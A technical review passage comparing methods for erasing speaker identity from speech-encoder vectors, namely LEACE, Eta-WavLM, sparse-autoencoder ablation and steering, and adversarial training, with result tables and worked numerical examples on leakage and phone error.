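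Naowarat and colleagues then split each vector into the part inside the speaker subspace and the part left after deleting it. They trained linear probes for speaker and phone on both parts, which gives four measures:

| Measure | What the probe does | Best possible | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Speaker accuracy inside the subspace | 79.9% | 2.7% |
| Leakage | Speaker accuracy on what remains | 2.7% | 79.9% |
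| Purity | Phone error rate inside the subspace | 92.2% | 12.2% |
| Interference | Phone error rate on what remains | 12.2% | 92.2% |

The limits are the results from the unedited vectors (79.9% speaker accuracy and a 12.2% phone error rate) and from always guessing the most common speaker or phone. An ideal speaker subspace would contain all the speaker information and no phone information. For privacy, leakage matters most, while interference measures how much content is lost.

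When Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to the 40 people in the test, leakage (how often a probe could name the speaker from a single slice of speech) fell to 2.7%, the lowest value possible. When they fitted it to 40 other people, leakage was 54.4%. Phone recognition barely changed in either case.

The choice of method made little difference. They compared five ways of finding the subspace, including the PCA on speaker averages that Liu and colleagues had used, and deleted 40 random directions as a baseline:

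| Method, fitted to 40 other speakers | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% | 88.3% | 12.5% |
| PCA on speaker averages | 18.1% | 54.3% | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| Covariance with speaker labels | 18.0% | 54.4% | 39.4% | 12.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.8% | 63.6% | 88.3% | 12.4% |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 47.3% | 63.0% | 73.8% | 12.4% |
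| Random directions | 7.5% | 77.4% | 42.3% | 12.4% |

LEACE and PCA leak equal amounts of speaker information, but the subspace LEACE finds contains much less speech content. A probe restricted to the PCA subspace recognises most phones correctly, so that subspace also contains a good deal of content.

The PCA result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' 2023 claim that their method effectively eliminates speaker information and also works for unseen speakers. Both findings can be true, since Liu and colleagues tested smaller encoders of a different kind, but an engineer cannot assume that the 2023 finding holds for HuBERT.

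Naowarat and colleagues also checked LEACE at every layer. Speaker subspaces in the early layers captured more of the new speakers' identity than those in the middle layers, but also left more of it outside. No layer had a subspace fitted to 40 people that both contained most of the speaker information and left little behind.

More speakers and more directions both help. The researchers refitted LEACE to 1,172 people and varied the number of dimensions they deleted, out of a total of 768:

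| Dimensions deleted | Leakage | Phone error rate on what remains | Phone error rate inside the deleted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% | 83.9% |
| 200 | 15.4% | 13.2% | 73.5% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| 400 | 8.7% | 15.2% | 44.9% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% | 30.2% |
| 600 | 5.3% | 21.3% | 19.0% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% | 13.9% |

Using almost thirty times as many speakers with the same 40 dimensions lowered leakage from 54.4% to 39.7%. Getting it below 10% required deleting 400 dimensions, more than half the space. This did surprisingly little harm to phone recognition, because phone information is redundant too. With 500 dimensions deleted, the deleted part alone was enough to recognise about 70% of phones, yet the phone error rate on the remaining part had risen only from 12.2% to 17.1%. Deleting 700 dimensions tripled the phone error rate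 and still left speaker accuracy a little above the 2.7% floor.

These figures probably understate the risk to speakers, because the probe used only one slice at a time and even a short recording contains hundreds. If the traces in different slices are even partly independent, an attacker who combines them will do better than 6.9%, possibly much better.

### Why an open-ended set of people is harder

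LEACE removes the directions along which the fitted speakers' averages differ. It protects a new speaker only if their average differs from the overall average along those directions.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose a third speaker, Chloe, has a voice that adds (0, 1) to every vector. Her "ah" is at (2, 3) and her "s" at (−2, −1). The edit fitted to Ana and Ben subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first number, which moves her vectors to (3, 3) and (−1, −1). Her average is now (1, 1), while Ana and Ben share an average of (0, 0), so a linear classifier can again do better than guessing. Her average is 1.41 away from each of theirs, the same as before the edit. An engineer could refit LEACE with Chloe included, but the three averages differ along two directions and the vectors have only two dimensions, so deleting both directions would remove everything, including the sounds.

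HuBERT's vectors have more dimensions, but the same reasoning applies. The averages of 40 people can differ from one another along at most 39 directions, which leaves 729 along which a new speaker might be distinguishable. The results with 1,172 speakers show that voices differ along hundreds of directions. If there were only a few dozen, 40 people might be enough to find nearly all of them. Many of the differences are slight, but a slight difference is enough to identify someone whose own speech varies even less along that direction.

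For phones, a larger sample improves the estimate of the same 39 averages, because a new speaker of English still uses roughly the same sounds. Naowarat and colleagues tested this by erasing phones with LEACE, again fitting the edit on one group of people and testing it on another. Phone accuracy fell from 87.8% to 29.6%, where chance is 7.8%. About 27% of the above-chance accuracy survived, compared with 67% when they erased speakers. So even with a fixed set of classes, the edit transferred imperfectly to new data, though far better than it did for speakers. They expect other open-ended categories, such as faces and the world's languages, to cause the same difficulty as speakers.

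A service with a fixed list of users could avoid some of this by fitting the edit to those users. The 2.7% leakage that Naowarat and colleagues found for fitted speakers is promising, but the slices used for fitting and testing came from the same collection of audiobook readings. If a user calls with a cold or from another phone, their average might differ from the one the edit removes. Most people a privacy filter is meant to protect will also never have given the engineer any recordings to fit the edit to.

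### A separate correction for each voice

Another approach is to compute the correction from the new speaker's own voice. In *Eta-WavLM*, Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) do this with a speaker embedding, which can be computed from any recording. They assume that each WavLM vector is the sum of a part that a linear formula can predict from the embedding and a remainder. They subtract the predicted part and keep the remainder, which they call eta.

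To fit the formula, they ran the roughly 1,000 hours of LibriSpeech training data through two existing networks. WavLM-Large gave 1,024 numbers for each slice at layer 15, and they kept 100 random slices per utterance. A speaker-recognition network called ECAPA-TDNN gave a 192-number embedding of each utterance, which they compressed to 128 numbers with PCA. They then chose a matrix A and a constant vector b so that Aᵀd + b came as close as possible, in squared error, to the WavLM vectors s from an utterance with compressed embedding d. For a new recording, the edit computes d and subtracts:

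η = s − (Aᵀd + b)

Since d describes the whole utterance, the edit subtracts the same vector from every slice. The sounds therefore keep their positions relative to one another, and any differences between speakers in those relative positions remain.

A least-squares fit leaves a remainder, η, that is uncorrelated with the embedding on the fitting data, so no linear formula can predict the embedding from η better than a constant would. This guarantee is weaker than LEACE's, which is that speakers have equal averages. Two people's averages in η match only if the fit predicts both of their original averages equally well, and any error in those predictions stays in the vectors as a trace of the speaker. The subtracted part can also vary along at most 128 directions, one for each number in d. If WavLM spreads speaker information as widely as HuBERT does, 128 directions will not cover it.

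The edit also risks adding speaker information, because it uses information about the speaker to change the vectors. EleutherAI, the research group that published LEACE, describes a variant that uses each example's true class label and warns that it can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one number in a vector is always 0 or 1, and is 1 in 30% of Ana's slices and 50% of Ben's. One slice reveals very little about who is speaking. After an edit subtracts each speaker's own average, Ana's values are −0.3 and 0.7, and Ben's are −0.5 and 0.5. Both speakers now average zero, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but the exact value in a single slice identifies the speaker. LEACE cannot add information like this because it applies the same rule to every vector, whoever is speaking. The warning seems relevant to Eta-WavLM too, because its subtraction depends on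 an embedding designed to distinguish speakers.

### Results for Eta-WavLM

Ruggiero and colleagues tested their method on ten LibriSpeech speakers who were not in the fitting data. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to identify the speaker of each of 1,285 utterances, training on four-fifths of the utterances and testing on the rest, in rotation. Accuracy was 82.30% with the original WavLM vectors and 55.73% with the edited ones. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so roughly 63% of the above-chance accuracy remained after the edit. Ruggiero and colleagues acknowledge that traces of identity remain and suggest that the quality of the speaker embedding may be responsible.

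Their comparison of embeddings supports that explanation. A poor embedding misses differences between speakers, so subtraction doesn't remove them. Without compression, accuracy after the edit was 74.01% with Resemblyzer, an older speaker encoder, and 60.87% with ECAPA-TDNN. With ECAPA-TDNN embeddings compressed to 64 numbers, accuracy was 58.14%, and with 128 it was 55.73%.

They also used the edited vectors for voice conversion, training one version of their system to convert any speaker's vectors into a female narrator's voice and another to convert them into a male narrator's. They used a speech recogniser to measure how well the output preserved the words, and a speaker-verification model to compare the output with recordings of both the target and the original speaker. Similarity is given here as a percentage. Twenty listeners rated the quality from 1 to 5.

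| | Female target: WavLM | Female target: Eta-WavLM | Male target: WavLM | Male target: Eta-WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 4.56% | 3.81% | 5.14% | 4.64% |
| Similarity to target | 89.52% | 92.46% | 86.18% | 89.32% |
| Similarity to original speaker | 52.77% | 47.60% | 54.30% | 48.25% |
| Listener rating | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 3.79 |

Eta-WavLM also beat four other methods of separating speaker from content on all of these measures. This is good evidence that the subtraction helps voice conversion, but much weaker evidence that it protects privacy. The converter is trained to produce one narrator's voice from any input, so it hides much of the original speaker even when the vectors are unedited. The similarity scores also come from an existing verification model that compares converted speech with natural recordings, which corresponds to an ignorant attacker. Without a score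 for pairs of unrelated people, it is unclear whether 47.60% indicates any remaining resemblance.

In October 2026, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, tested Eta-WavLM again as a comparison for their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder. Their probes identified the speaker almost as easily after the subtraction as before it:

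| | Ruggiero and colleagues | Guta and colleagues, LibriSpeech | Guta and colleagues, MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM-Large vectors | Layer 15 | Average of the layers | Average of the layers |
| Number of speakers | 10 | 251 | 700 |
| Speech | Audiobooks | Audiobooks | Podcasts |
| Speaker accuracy before the edit | 82.30% | 97.35% | 74.86% |
| Speaker accuracy after the edit | 55.73% | 95.41% | 66.22% |

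The larger number of speakers cannot explain why so much accuracy survived. Naming one speaker out of 251 is harder than naming one out of ten, which on its own should have lowered the figures for Guta and colleagues. Unfamiliar voices are not a good explanation either. The 251 speakers come from part of LibriSpeech's training data, and Ruggiero and colleagues fitted the original formula to all of that data. If Guta and colleagues fitted theirs to the same data, their edit had the advantage of being fitted to the speakers in the test.

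The choice of layers could explain some of the gap. Guta and colleagues normalised the vectors at each layer of WavLM-Large and averaged them across layers, including the early ones, where speaker information is usually easiest to read. Ruggiero and colleagues used only layer 15 of 24, and Chiu and colleagues found that speaker accuracy dips in the middle layers of several large encoders. A linear formula that removes much of the speaker information at layer 15 might remove a smaller share from the average of all layers.

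The probe is at least as likely to explain the gap. On unedited vectors, the support vector machine misidentified the speaker almost 18% of the time in a set of ten. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers were wrong far less often with 20 speakers, even at the final layer of a smaller WavLM. The support vector machine therefore probably missed information in the original vectors that a better probe would have found, and it may have missed more in the edited ones. The way a probe pools, or combines, the slices of an utterance can have a large effect on its results, but neither team describes how its speaker probe did this. Training the same probe on layer 15 and on the averaged layers would show how much of the gap comes from the probe and how much from the choice of layers.

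Compressing the embedding probably matters less. Guta and colleagues also used ECAPA-TDNN embeddings but do not mention reducing them to 128 dimensions. In the original tests, skipping that step raised speaker accuracy by only about five percentage points.

Speaker accuracy on LibriSpeech in the re-test is so close to 100% that it is a poor measure of how much information the edit removed. The error rate rose from 2.65% to 4.59%, a large proportional increase, and a harder task might have shown a bigger fall in accuracy. On the podcasts, where accuracy started lower, it fell by 8.64 percentage points. Guessing among the 700 speakers would be right 0.14% of the time, so about 88% of the above-chance accuracy remained. The subtraction also removed some content and expression. Phone error rose from 28.82% to 29.80% on the podcasts and from 6.08% to 7.25% on LibriSpeech. An emotion probe's average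 accuracy across emotions fell from 59.73% to 55.11%, and the correlation between predicted and actual pitch fell from 0.637 to 0.589.

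## Does switching off sparse-autoencoder features remove the speaker?

Deleting a direction can remove content along with the speaker, because sounds, voices, emotion and background noise all share HuBERT's 768 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few units from a dictionary of thousands. Its designers hope each unit will respond to a single property. If some units responded only to the speaker, an engineer could switch them off without changing the words.

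### Switching off a unit

The autoencoder processes the vector x for each slice of speech in two steps:

z = TopK(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E is a matrix with one row per unit, so Ex + b gives every unit a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. D has one column per unit, and the reconstruction x̂ is the constant vector c plus each active unit's column multiplied by that unit's score. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the average ‖x − x̂‖², and needs no labels. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of this kind on HuBERT and Whisper, with 6,144 units for vectors of 768 numbers and an average of 50 active units per slice.

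To ablate (switch off) some units, an engineer encodes x, sets the chosen entries of z to zero, and decodes the rest. The result is

x′ = x̂ − Σ zᵢdᵢ

where the sum runs over the switched-off units and dᵢ is the column of D for unit i. This is a weaker operation than deleting the direction dᵢ. It subtracts only what unit i contributed, and other active units may contribute something along the same direction, since at most 768 of the 6,144 columns can be perpendicular to one another.

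The reconstruction, x̂, is never perfect, so the engineer also has to decide whether to discard the error, x − x̂, or add it back. Discarding it loses whatever content it held, and adding it back restores everything the autoencoder failed to represent. Suppose each vector has three dimensions. The autoencoder has one unit for the sound "ah", which points along the first dimension, and one for a deep voice, which points along the second. It has no unit for the third dimension, along which Ana and Ben differ slightly.

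| | Ana, "ah" | Ben, "ah" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (2, 0, 0.1) | (2, 3, −0.1) |
| Reconstruction | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0) |
| Deep-voice unit off, error discarded | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Deep-voice unit off, error added back | (2, 0, 0.1) | (2, 0, −0.1) |

With the error discarded, the two speakers become identical. With it added back, a linear classifier can separate them again.

Discarding the error sometimes does little harm. When Aparin and colleagues passed the output of Whisper's last encoder layer through their autoencoder without switching anything off, Whisper's word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.2%. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger errors in CosyVoice3, a speech synthesiser built around a small language model. The reconstructions reproduced 97% to 99% of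 the variance in the early layers but only 82% at layer 20, and they were generally worse for speech than for text.

The error is also partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used only a linear formula to predict it from the original vector in three text models. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. Larger and smaller autoencoders reconstructed mostly the same passages poorly.

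Speaker identity seems likely to end up in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder is trained to minimize squared error, and using one of its 50 active units to encode a slight difference does little to reduce that error. Many of the differences between voices are slight. A speaker probe trained on the reconstruction error alone would show whether it identifies the speaker, but neither Aparin and colleagues nor Guta and colleagues report one.

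### One property, several units

Identity can also survive in units that the engineer did not switch off, because one property may be spread across several. Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, trained autoencoders on about 1.1 million speaker embeddings from customer-service calls by some 29,000 people. In an autoencoder with 200 units, of which 20 could be active at once, one unit detected Spanish. It was active for 95.5% of the Spanish recordings, and 99.2% of the recordings that activated it were Spanish.

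In the 300-unit dictionary, the Spanish unit had split into one for Spanish-speaking women and another for Spanish-speaking men. In most of the larger dictionaries, the best single unit detected only about 70% of the Spanish recordings, which is also the share of them that came from women. An engineer who switched off "the Spanish unit" in one of those dictionaries would leave the men's unit working. The training objective doesn't fix how finely a dictionary divides a property, so the number of units to look for changes with the dictionary's size.

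A recording is mostly either in Spanish or not, but pitch, loudness and speaking rate vary continuously, and Pluth and colleagues could not tell how their autoencoders represented them. *LISE* (2026) argues more generally that large sparse dictionaries for speaker embeddings scatter continuous voice characteristics over many weakly active units. It instead proposes using 5 to 50 perpendicular components and giving each voice a weight on each one. Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026), in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, compared sparsity and perpendicularity on speaker embeddings and found that they worked comparably well for producing interpretable units.

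If the objection is right, there may be no unit for an individual voice. A voice would be a combination of values on units that all speakers share, so removing identity would mean switching off every unit whose value helps distinguish one speaker from another.

### Sparse codes still identify people

Forcing vectors through a sparse code does not hide the speaker by itself, and it can make the speaker easier to identify. Peng, Chen and Hain (2026), in *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, trained 20 autoencoders on each of three encoders and tested the codes on several tasks, including naming one of 1,251 speakers. For WavLM, the largest dictionary (4,608 units) gave these results:

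| Active units per slice | Speaker accuracy | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 58.14% | 6.50% |
| 64 | 55.42% | 5.19% |
| 128 | 53.87% | 4.77% |
| 256 | 53.33% | 4.67% |

The best speaker accuracy from WavLM's codes was 12.7% higher, in relative terms, than from its final-layer vectors, which implies about 52% for the vectors. The best codes for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 improved on their encoders' vectors by 13.2% and 7.2%. In the table, allowing fewer active units raised speaker accuracy and made phone recognition worse, which is the opposite of what a privacy filter should do.

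Peng and colleagues estimated how much the pattern of active and inactive units revealed about the speaker's identity. Codes with more active units revealed more by this estimate, yet the probe identified speakers less accurately from them. The researchers conclude that speaker identification benefits from compressing away irrelevant detail.

### Few units to detect, thousands to erase

Aparin and colleagues measured how many units one would have to switch off to erase a property. They tested four properties: gender, accent (five English accents), emotion (five emotions), and whether a recording was noisy. For each property, they ranked all 6,144 units by Fisher score, which measures how far apart the class averages are relative to the spread within each class. They then trained classifiers on vectors reconstructed from only the highest-ranked units, and on vectors reconstructed from all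 the other units. Neither set of vectors included the reconstruction error.

About 10 to 150 units held most of the information needed for the two-way distinctions, gender and noise. Accents and emotions needed 500 to 3,000. Removing a property completely was much harder, and Aparin and colleagues give a figure of about 2,000 units in their discussion of accent. They attribute the difficulty to redundancy, since speech sounds, rhythm and intonation all carry an accent.

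The abstract of *AudioSAE* gives a lower figure for erasing a concept, 19% to 27% of the units rather than 33% (2,000 of 6,144). That range comes from a separate experiment on recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. Switching off the 1,152 units most useful for recognising the letter "A" (19% of the total) erased it almost entirely. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% of the units were off, so the upper end of the range marks where the edit starts to damage neighbouring sounds. Neither end describes accent or gender. The appendix plots curves for all four properties but doesn't list a count for each.

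In the letter experiment, one or two units were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy, but erasing a vowel took more than 1,000 units.

That count depends heavily on the probe. Aparin and colleagues first used their classifier's default penalty on large weights, which makes faint signals harder to exploit. A vowel then seemed to disappear after they removed 160 to 400 units, but when they dropped the penalty, the classifier still recognised the vowel until more than 1,000 were gone. They prefer the unpenalised version as the more rigorous test, but warn that it was numerically unstable because they had more units than training examples.

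Units chosen in one autoencoder are also hard to match to units in another. Aparin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the same HuBERT vectors from a different random start, and counted two units as matching if they were active on largely the same slices. Their abstract reports that over half the units are stable, which holds for layers 10 and 12, where 4,295 and 3,164 of the 6,144 units had a match. At layer 4 only 1,768 did, and at layer 1 only 419, or 7%. Speaker information is usually easiest to read in the early layers, so an engineer looking for speaker units there would get a largely different list from each training run.

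Selecting individual numbers works no better in ordinary embeddings, which have no sparse code. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports a test of a published method on photographs of faces. The method replaced the 100 coordinates, out of 512, that it judged most informative about race, gender or age, but a linear probe's accuracy fell by less than 1%.

*AudioSAE* provides evidence only about attributes that many people share. Aparin and colleagues did not try to remove individual identity, and they list speaker verification as future work. Identity should be harder to erase than accent, because accent is only one cue that distinguishes people.

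### Sorting the units into two groups

Guta and colleagues did test identity. They trained the dictionary to separate speaker information from the rest, rather than searching a finished dictionary for speaker units. Their autoencoder has 5,120 units, 256 of them active in each slice, and every unit belongs to one of two groups. The linguistic group is meant to hold speech sounds, and the paralinguistic group is meant to hold speaker identity, emotion and prosody (pitch and loudness). Switching off the speaker means discarding the paralinguistic group.

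They assigned the units to groups in two ways. Under fixed routing, the linguistic group has 4,096 units from the start, with 240 active per slice, and the other group has 1,024, with 16 active per slice. Under learned routing, training chooses each unit's group during the first 4,000 steps. The assignment then freezes, and each group keeps a quota of active units based on how many it had been using.

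Three objectives shape the code during training. First, the whole code must reconstruct the encoder's vectors. Second, a phone recogniser trains the linguistic group to encode phones, while classifiers train the paralinguistic group to encode speaker, emotion and prosody. Third, adversarial classifiers learn to predict speaker, emotion and prosody from the linguistic group and phones from the paralinguistic group, and the units are trained to make these predictions fail.

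Guta and colleagues measured the outcome by freezing everything and then training new probes. They tested WavLM-Large and SPEAR XLarge, another self-supervised encoder, with autoencoders trained on LibriSpeech or MSP-Podcast. Chance accuracy is 0.4% for the 251 LibriSpeech speakers and 0.14% for the 700 podcast speakers.

| Encoder | Units given to the probe | Speaker accuracy, LibriSpeech | Phone error, LibriSpeech | Speaker accuracy, podcasts | Phone error, podcasts |
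|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR | All, ordinary autoencoder | 99.6% | 6.00% | 61.74% | 32.37% |
| SPEAR | Linguistic group, fixed routing | 6.2% | 10.02% | 20.67% | 30.58% |
| SPEAR | Linguistic group, learned routing | 0.6% | 8.94% | 32.29% | 35.01% |
| WavLM | All, ordinary autoencoder | 100.0% | 6.84% | 60.79% | 30.86% |
| WavLM | Linguistic group, fixed routing | 0.8% | 10.68% | 18.62% | 31.45% |
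| WavLM | Linguistic group, learned routing | 14.8% | 9.40% | 29.19% | 31.90% |

On LibriSpeech, two of the four versions lowered speaker accuracy almost to chance, while Eta-WavLM barely lowered it on the same speakers. But the results were inconsistent. With the same training settings, learned routing gave the lowest speaker accuracy with SPEAR and the highest with WavLM (14.8%, about 37 times chance).

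On the podcasts, no version came close to removing the speaker's identity. The probe still identified the right person out of 700 in 18.6% to 32.3% of recordings, which is 130 to 226 times the rate expected from guessing.

Even these figures may be too low. The whole code includes the paralinguistic group, so it must contain at least as much information about the speaker. Yet with fixed routing on SPEAR's podcast vectors, the probe was right 76.47% of the time using the paralinguistic group and 65.98% using the whole code. Its accuracy was lower with the whole code in all four podcast versions. The probe evidently missed speaker information in the whole code, and it may have missed some in the linguistic group too.

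### What did the removing?

Guta and colleagues also retrained the SPEAR autoencoder on LibriSpeech without some of the adversaries. The probes' results for the linguistic group separate the effect of the adversaries from the effect of everything else:

| Adversaries used in training | Speaker accuracy, fixed | Phone error, fixed | Speaker accuracy, learned | Phone error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
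| All | 6.2% | 10.02% | 0.6% | 8.94% |
| All except phone | 1.6% | 11.01% | 0.6% | 9.90% |
| All except speaker | 100.0% | 4.63% | 99.8% | 5.00% |
| None | 99.8% | 4.49% | 99.8% | 4.75% |

Without the speaker adversary, the speaker could be identified from the linguistic group essentially every time. The code was just as sparse, the units were still sorted into two groups, and the classifiers still encouraged the paralinguistic group to encode the speaker, but none of this discouraged the linguistic group from encoding the speaker too. The adversary removed the speaker information from the linguistic group, while the sparse code provided the units it acted on and possibly a convenient place to move that information.

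Guta and colleagues did not train the same adversary on a dense layer of the same size, so it is unclear whether the sparse code helped. If a dense layer performed as well, the method would amount to adversarial training with a more interpretable output.

The table also gives a better estimate of how much removing the speaker harms content. Phone errors on LibriSpeech were 37% to 67% higher than with an ordinary autoencoder across the two encoders, but that autoencoder was not trained to recognise phones. Compared with SPEAR versions that had every pressure except the speaker adversary, phone errors roughly doubled, from 4.63% to 10.02% with fixed routing and from 5.00% to 8.94% with learned routing. On the podcasts, the linguistic group's phone error stayed within three points of the ordinary autoencoder's, but much more of the speaker remained.

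The speaker adversary was also limited because it received only the average of the linguistic units over the whole utterance. Training therefore did not directly penalize information that averaging destroys, such as the order and timing of sounds, or differences between speakers that appear in one sound and cancel in another. The linguistic units kept part of the prosody. The correlation between predicted and actual pitch fell to between 0.08 and 0.24 on the podcasts, but the correlation for loudness stayed between 0.78 and 0.90.

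### New speakers and swapped voices

The test used different recordings of the same 251 LibriSpeech speakers whose speech had trained the adversary. Erasing identity for a fixed group of speakers is easier, as the LEACE results showed, so a harder test applied the LibriSpeech-trained SPEAR autoencoders to the podcasts without changing them. New probes identified the speaker from the linguistic group 12.82% of the time with fixed routing and 3.00% with learned routing.

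This is encouraging, since the adversary was never given recordings of any of the 700 podcast speakers, and 3.00% is the lowest podcast figure in the study, though still about 21 times chance. But phone error rose to 43.92% and 44.56%, compared with 30.58% and 35.01% for autoencoders trained on podcasts. The units also lost much of the content, so speaker accuracy may have fallen partly because they represented unfamiliar recordings poorly.

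Guta and colleagues then took 250 pairs of similar-length utterances by different people, combined one person's linguistic units with the other's paralinguistic units, and decoded the mixture into SPEAR vectors. With fixed routing, a speaker classifier identified the person who supplied the paralinguistic units 98% of the time, and 99.57% of the phones still matched those of the person who supplied the linguistic units. Swapping the linguistic units instead changed the phones, and the speaker label stayed the same 96% of the time. Learned routing gave similar figures.

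The swaps show that the two groups control different things, but they are weaker evidence that the linguistic group is free of its original speaker. The classifier was trained on unmixed vectors, in which the paralinguistic units identify the speaker almost perfectly, so it could identify speakers without learning fainter traces elsewhere. An attacker could look for those traces by training a new classifier on mixed vectors, each labelled with the person who supplied its linguistic units. Guta and colleagues did not run this semi-informed attack on the mixed vectors or turn them into audio.

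It also matters whether the reconstruction error is added back. For WavLM on LibriSpeech, the mean squared error was 0.043 with the ordinary autoencoder and 0.108 or 0.113 with the routed ones. Probes on the linguistic group never receive this error. An engineer who added it back to repair the damage to content would restore a larger error than an ordinary autoencoder leaves, and no adversary would have acted on it.

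### Changing a voice without removing it

Engineers can also use the units to steer a voice, which means pushing it towards a chosen target. Koriagin and colleagues found a unit in CosyVoice3 that tracks speaker gender. Across 40 voices and 10 texts, a classifier gave the synthesised speech an average probability of 0.629 of being male. Pushing this one unit one way raised the average to 0.944, and pushing it the other way lowered the average to 0.063.

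Such control is consistent with the finding that erasing an attribute takes thousands of units. A single strong unit can change a classifier's output by outweighing the other signals, even while hundreds of weaker units still indicate the original voice. Removing the attribute requires suppressing every signal that any classifier could use. Koriagin and colleagues did not test whether a speaker verifier could still match the steered speech to the person whose voice the synthesiser was copying.

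*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing removal. A neural audio codec compresses speech into a short code and turns the code back into audio. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the codes of five codecs and looked for units that were active more often in one group of speakers than in another. They compared women with men, young adults with senior adults, and American speakers with British speakers and with South Asian speakers. For each comparison, they picked 30 units per group. To steer a recording from one group towards the other, they set the first group's units to −α and the second group's units to +α, but only where those units were already active.

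Setting α to 0 switches off both sets of units, so the edit ablates up to 60 units and is the same in either steering direction. In all five codecs, a classifier's estimated probability that women's recordings were female fell sharply. In three codecs, the same kind of edit made British recordings much more likely to be classified as American. Switching off two random sets of 30 units in Mimi, one of the codecs, barely changed gender predictions.

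The edit changed age less consistently. It sharply lowered the predicted age of senior speakers in four codecs, but attempts to raise the predicted age of young speakers had uneven results. Their predicted age reached 52 with the most responsive codec but stayed below its starting point with EnCodec at every strength. Increasing α did not always strengthen the intended change, and steering generally raised word error rates and lowered estimated sound quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that their units do not fully isolate these traits from other information in speech.

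The classifiers in these tests were trained on ordinary speech, so the results apply to an ignorant attacker, meaning one who doesn't account for the edits. The study also did not measure whether the steered recordings could be linked to the original speakers.

Stronger steering tends to do more damage. Aparin and colleagues steered 100 units in Whisper to stop it detecting speech in recordings that contained none. Moderate steering cut false detections from 37% to 11% and raised the word error rate on real speech to 5.5%. Tripling the strength almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

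Steering too far can also make the edit detectable. Pluth and colleagues steered speaker embeddings by setting their Spanish unit to −1, below its usual "off" value of zero. They scored each embedding by its similarity to the average Spanish embedding minus its similarity to the average English one. The edit moved the average score of Spanish recordings from 0.160 to −0.520, well past the −0.091 average of untouched English recordings. By this measure, the edited Spanish embeddings were further from ordinary English ones, on average, than before the edit. An attacker who knew about the edit could look for embeddings that were improbably English.

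## Does adversarial training remove the speaker?

Guta and colleagues' sparse autoencoder hid LibriSpeech speakers only when trained against a speaker classifier. This technique, called adversarial training, also works on ordinary encoders without a sparse code. The classifier, or adversary, predicts who is talking from the encoder's vectors. Training improves the classifier while changing the encoder to make the classifier do worse. The encoder must also perform a main task such as transcription, which keeps it from discarding all the information in the speech.

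### The gradient-reversal layer

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. The gradient of the loss gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and training adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted image features that were the same for synthetic pictures and real photographs. They attached a classifier that told the two apart and put a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier. The layer passes vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder.

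With speakers in place of picture types, the training looks for a balance point of

E = L_task − λ L_speaker

where L_task is the loss on the main task and L_speaker is the classifier's loss. The encoder lowers E and the classifier raises it. If c stands for the classifier's weights, e for the encoder's and μ for the step size, one step is:

c ← c − μ · ∂L_speaker/∂c

e ← e − μ · (∂L_task/∂e − λ · ∂L_speaker/∂e)

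The minus sign in front of λ is the only difference from ordinary training. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to make speakers easier to recognise.

Suppose each recording contains a single voice cue, s, which is +1 for Ana and −1 for Ben. The encoder outputs z = ws, and the classifier gives Ana the probability 1/(1 + e^(−vz)). The weights w and v start at 1, μ and λ are both 1, and there is no main task. For a recording of Ana, the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.73, so its loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. The gradient is −0.27 for both weights, so raising either one would lower the loss. The classifier's weight rises to v = 1 − (−0.27) = 1.27. The reversal layer changes the encoder's gradient to +0.27, so the encoder's weight falls to w = 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. A recording of Ben gives the same two updates, because the cue and the correct answer both change sign.

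The classifier now relies more on the cue and the encoder transmits less of it. Further steps give:

| Step | Encoder weight w | Classifier weight v | Probability given to the right speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 63% |
| 3 | −0.17 | 1.61 | 43% |
| 4 | −1.08 | 1.52 | 16% |

After two steps the encoder transmits about a third of the cue, as intended. Further updates push the cue past zero, and by the fourth step it is slightly stronger than it was originally, with its sign flipped. The classifier's weight is still positive, so it misidentifies the speaker every time, but a new classifier with a negative weight would always be correct. Smaller steps would slow this swing without ending it. Updating the classifier more often than the encoder would damp it.

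### Why a failed adversary proves little

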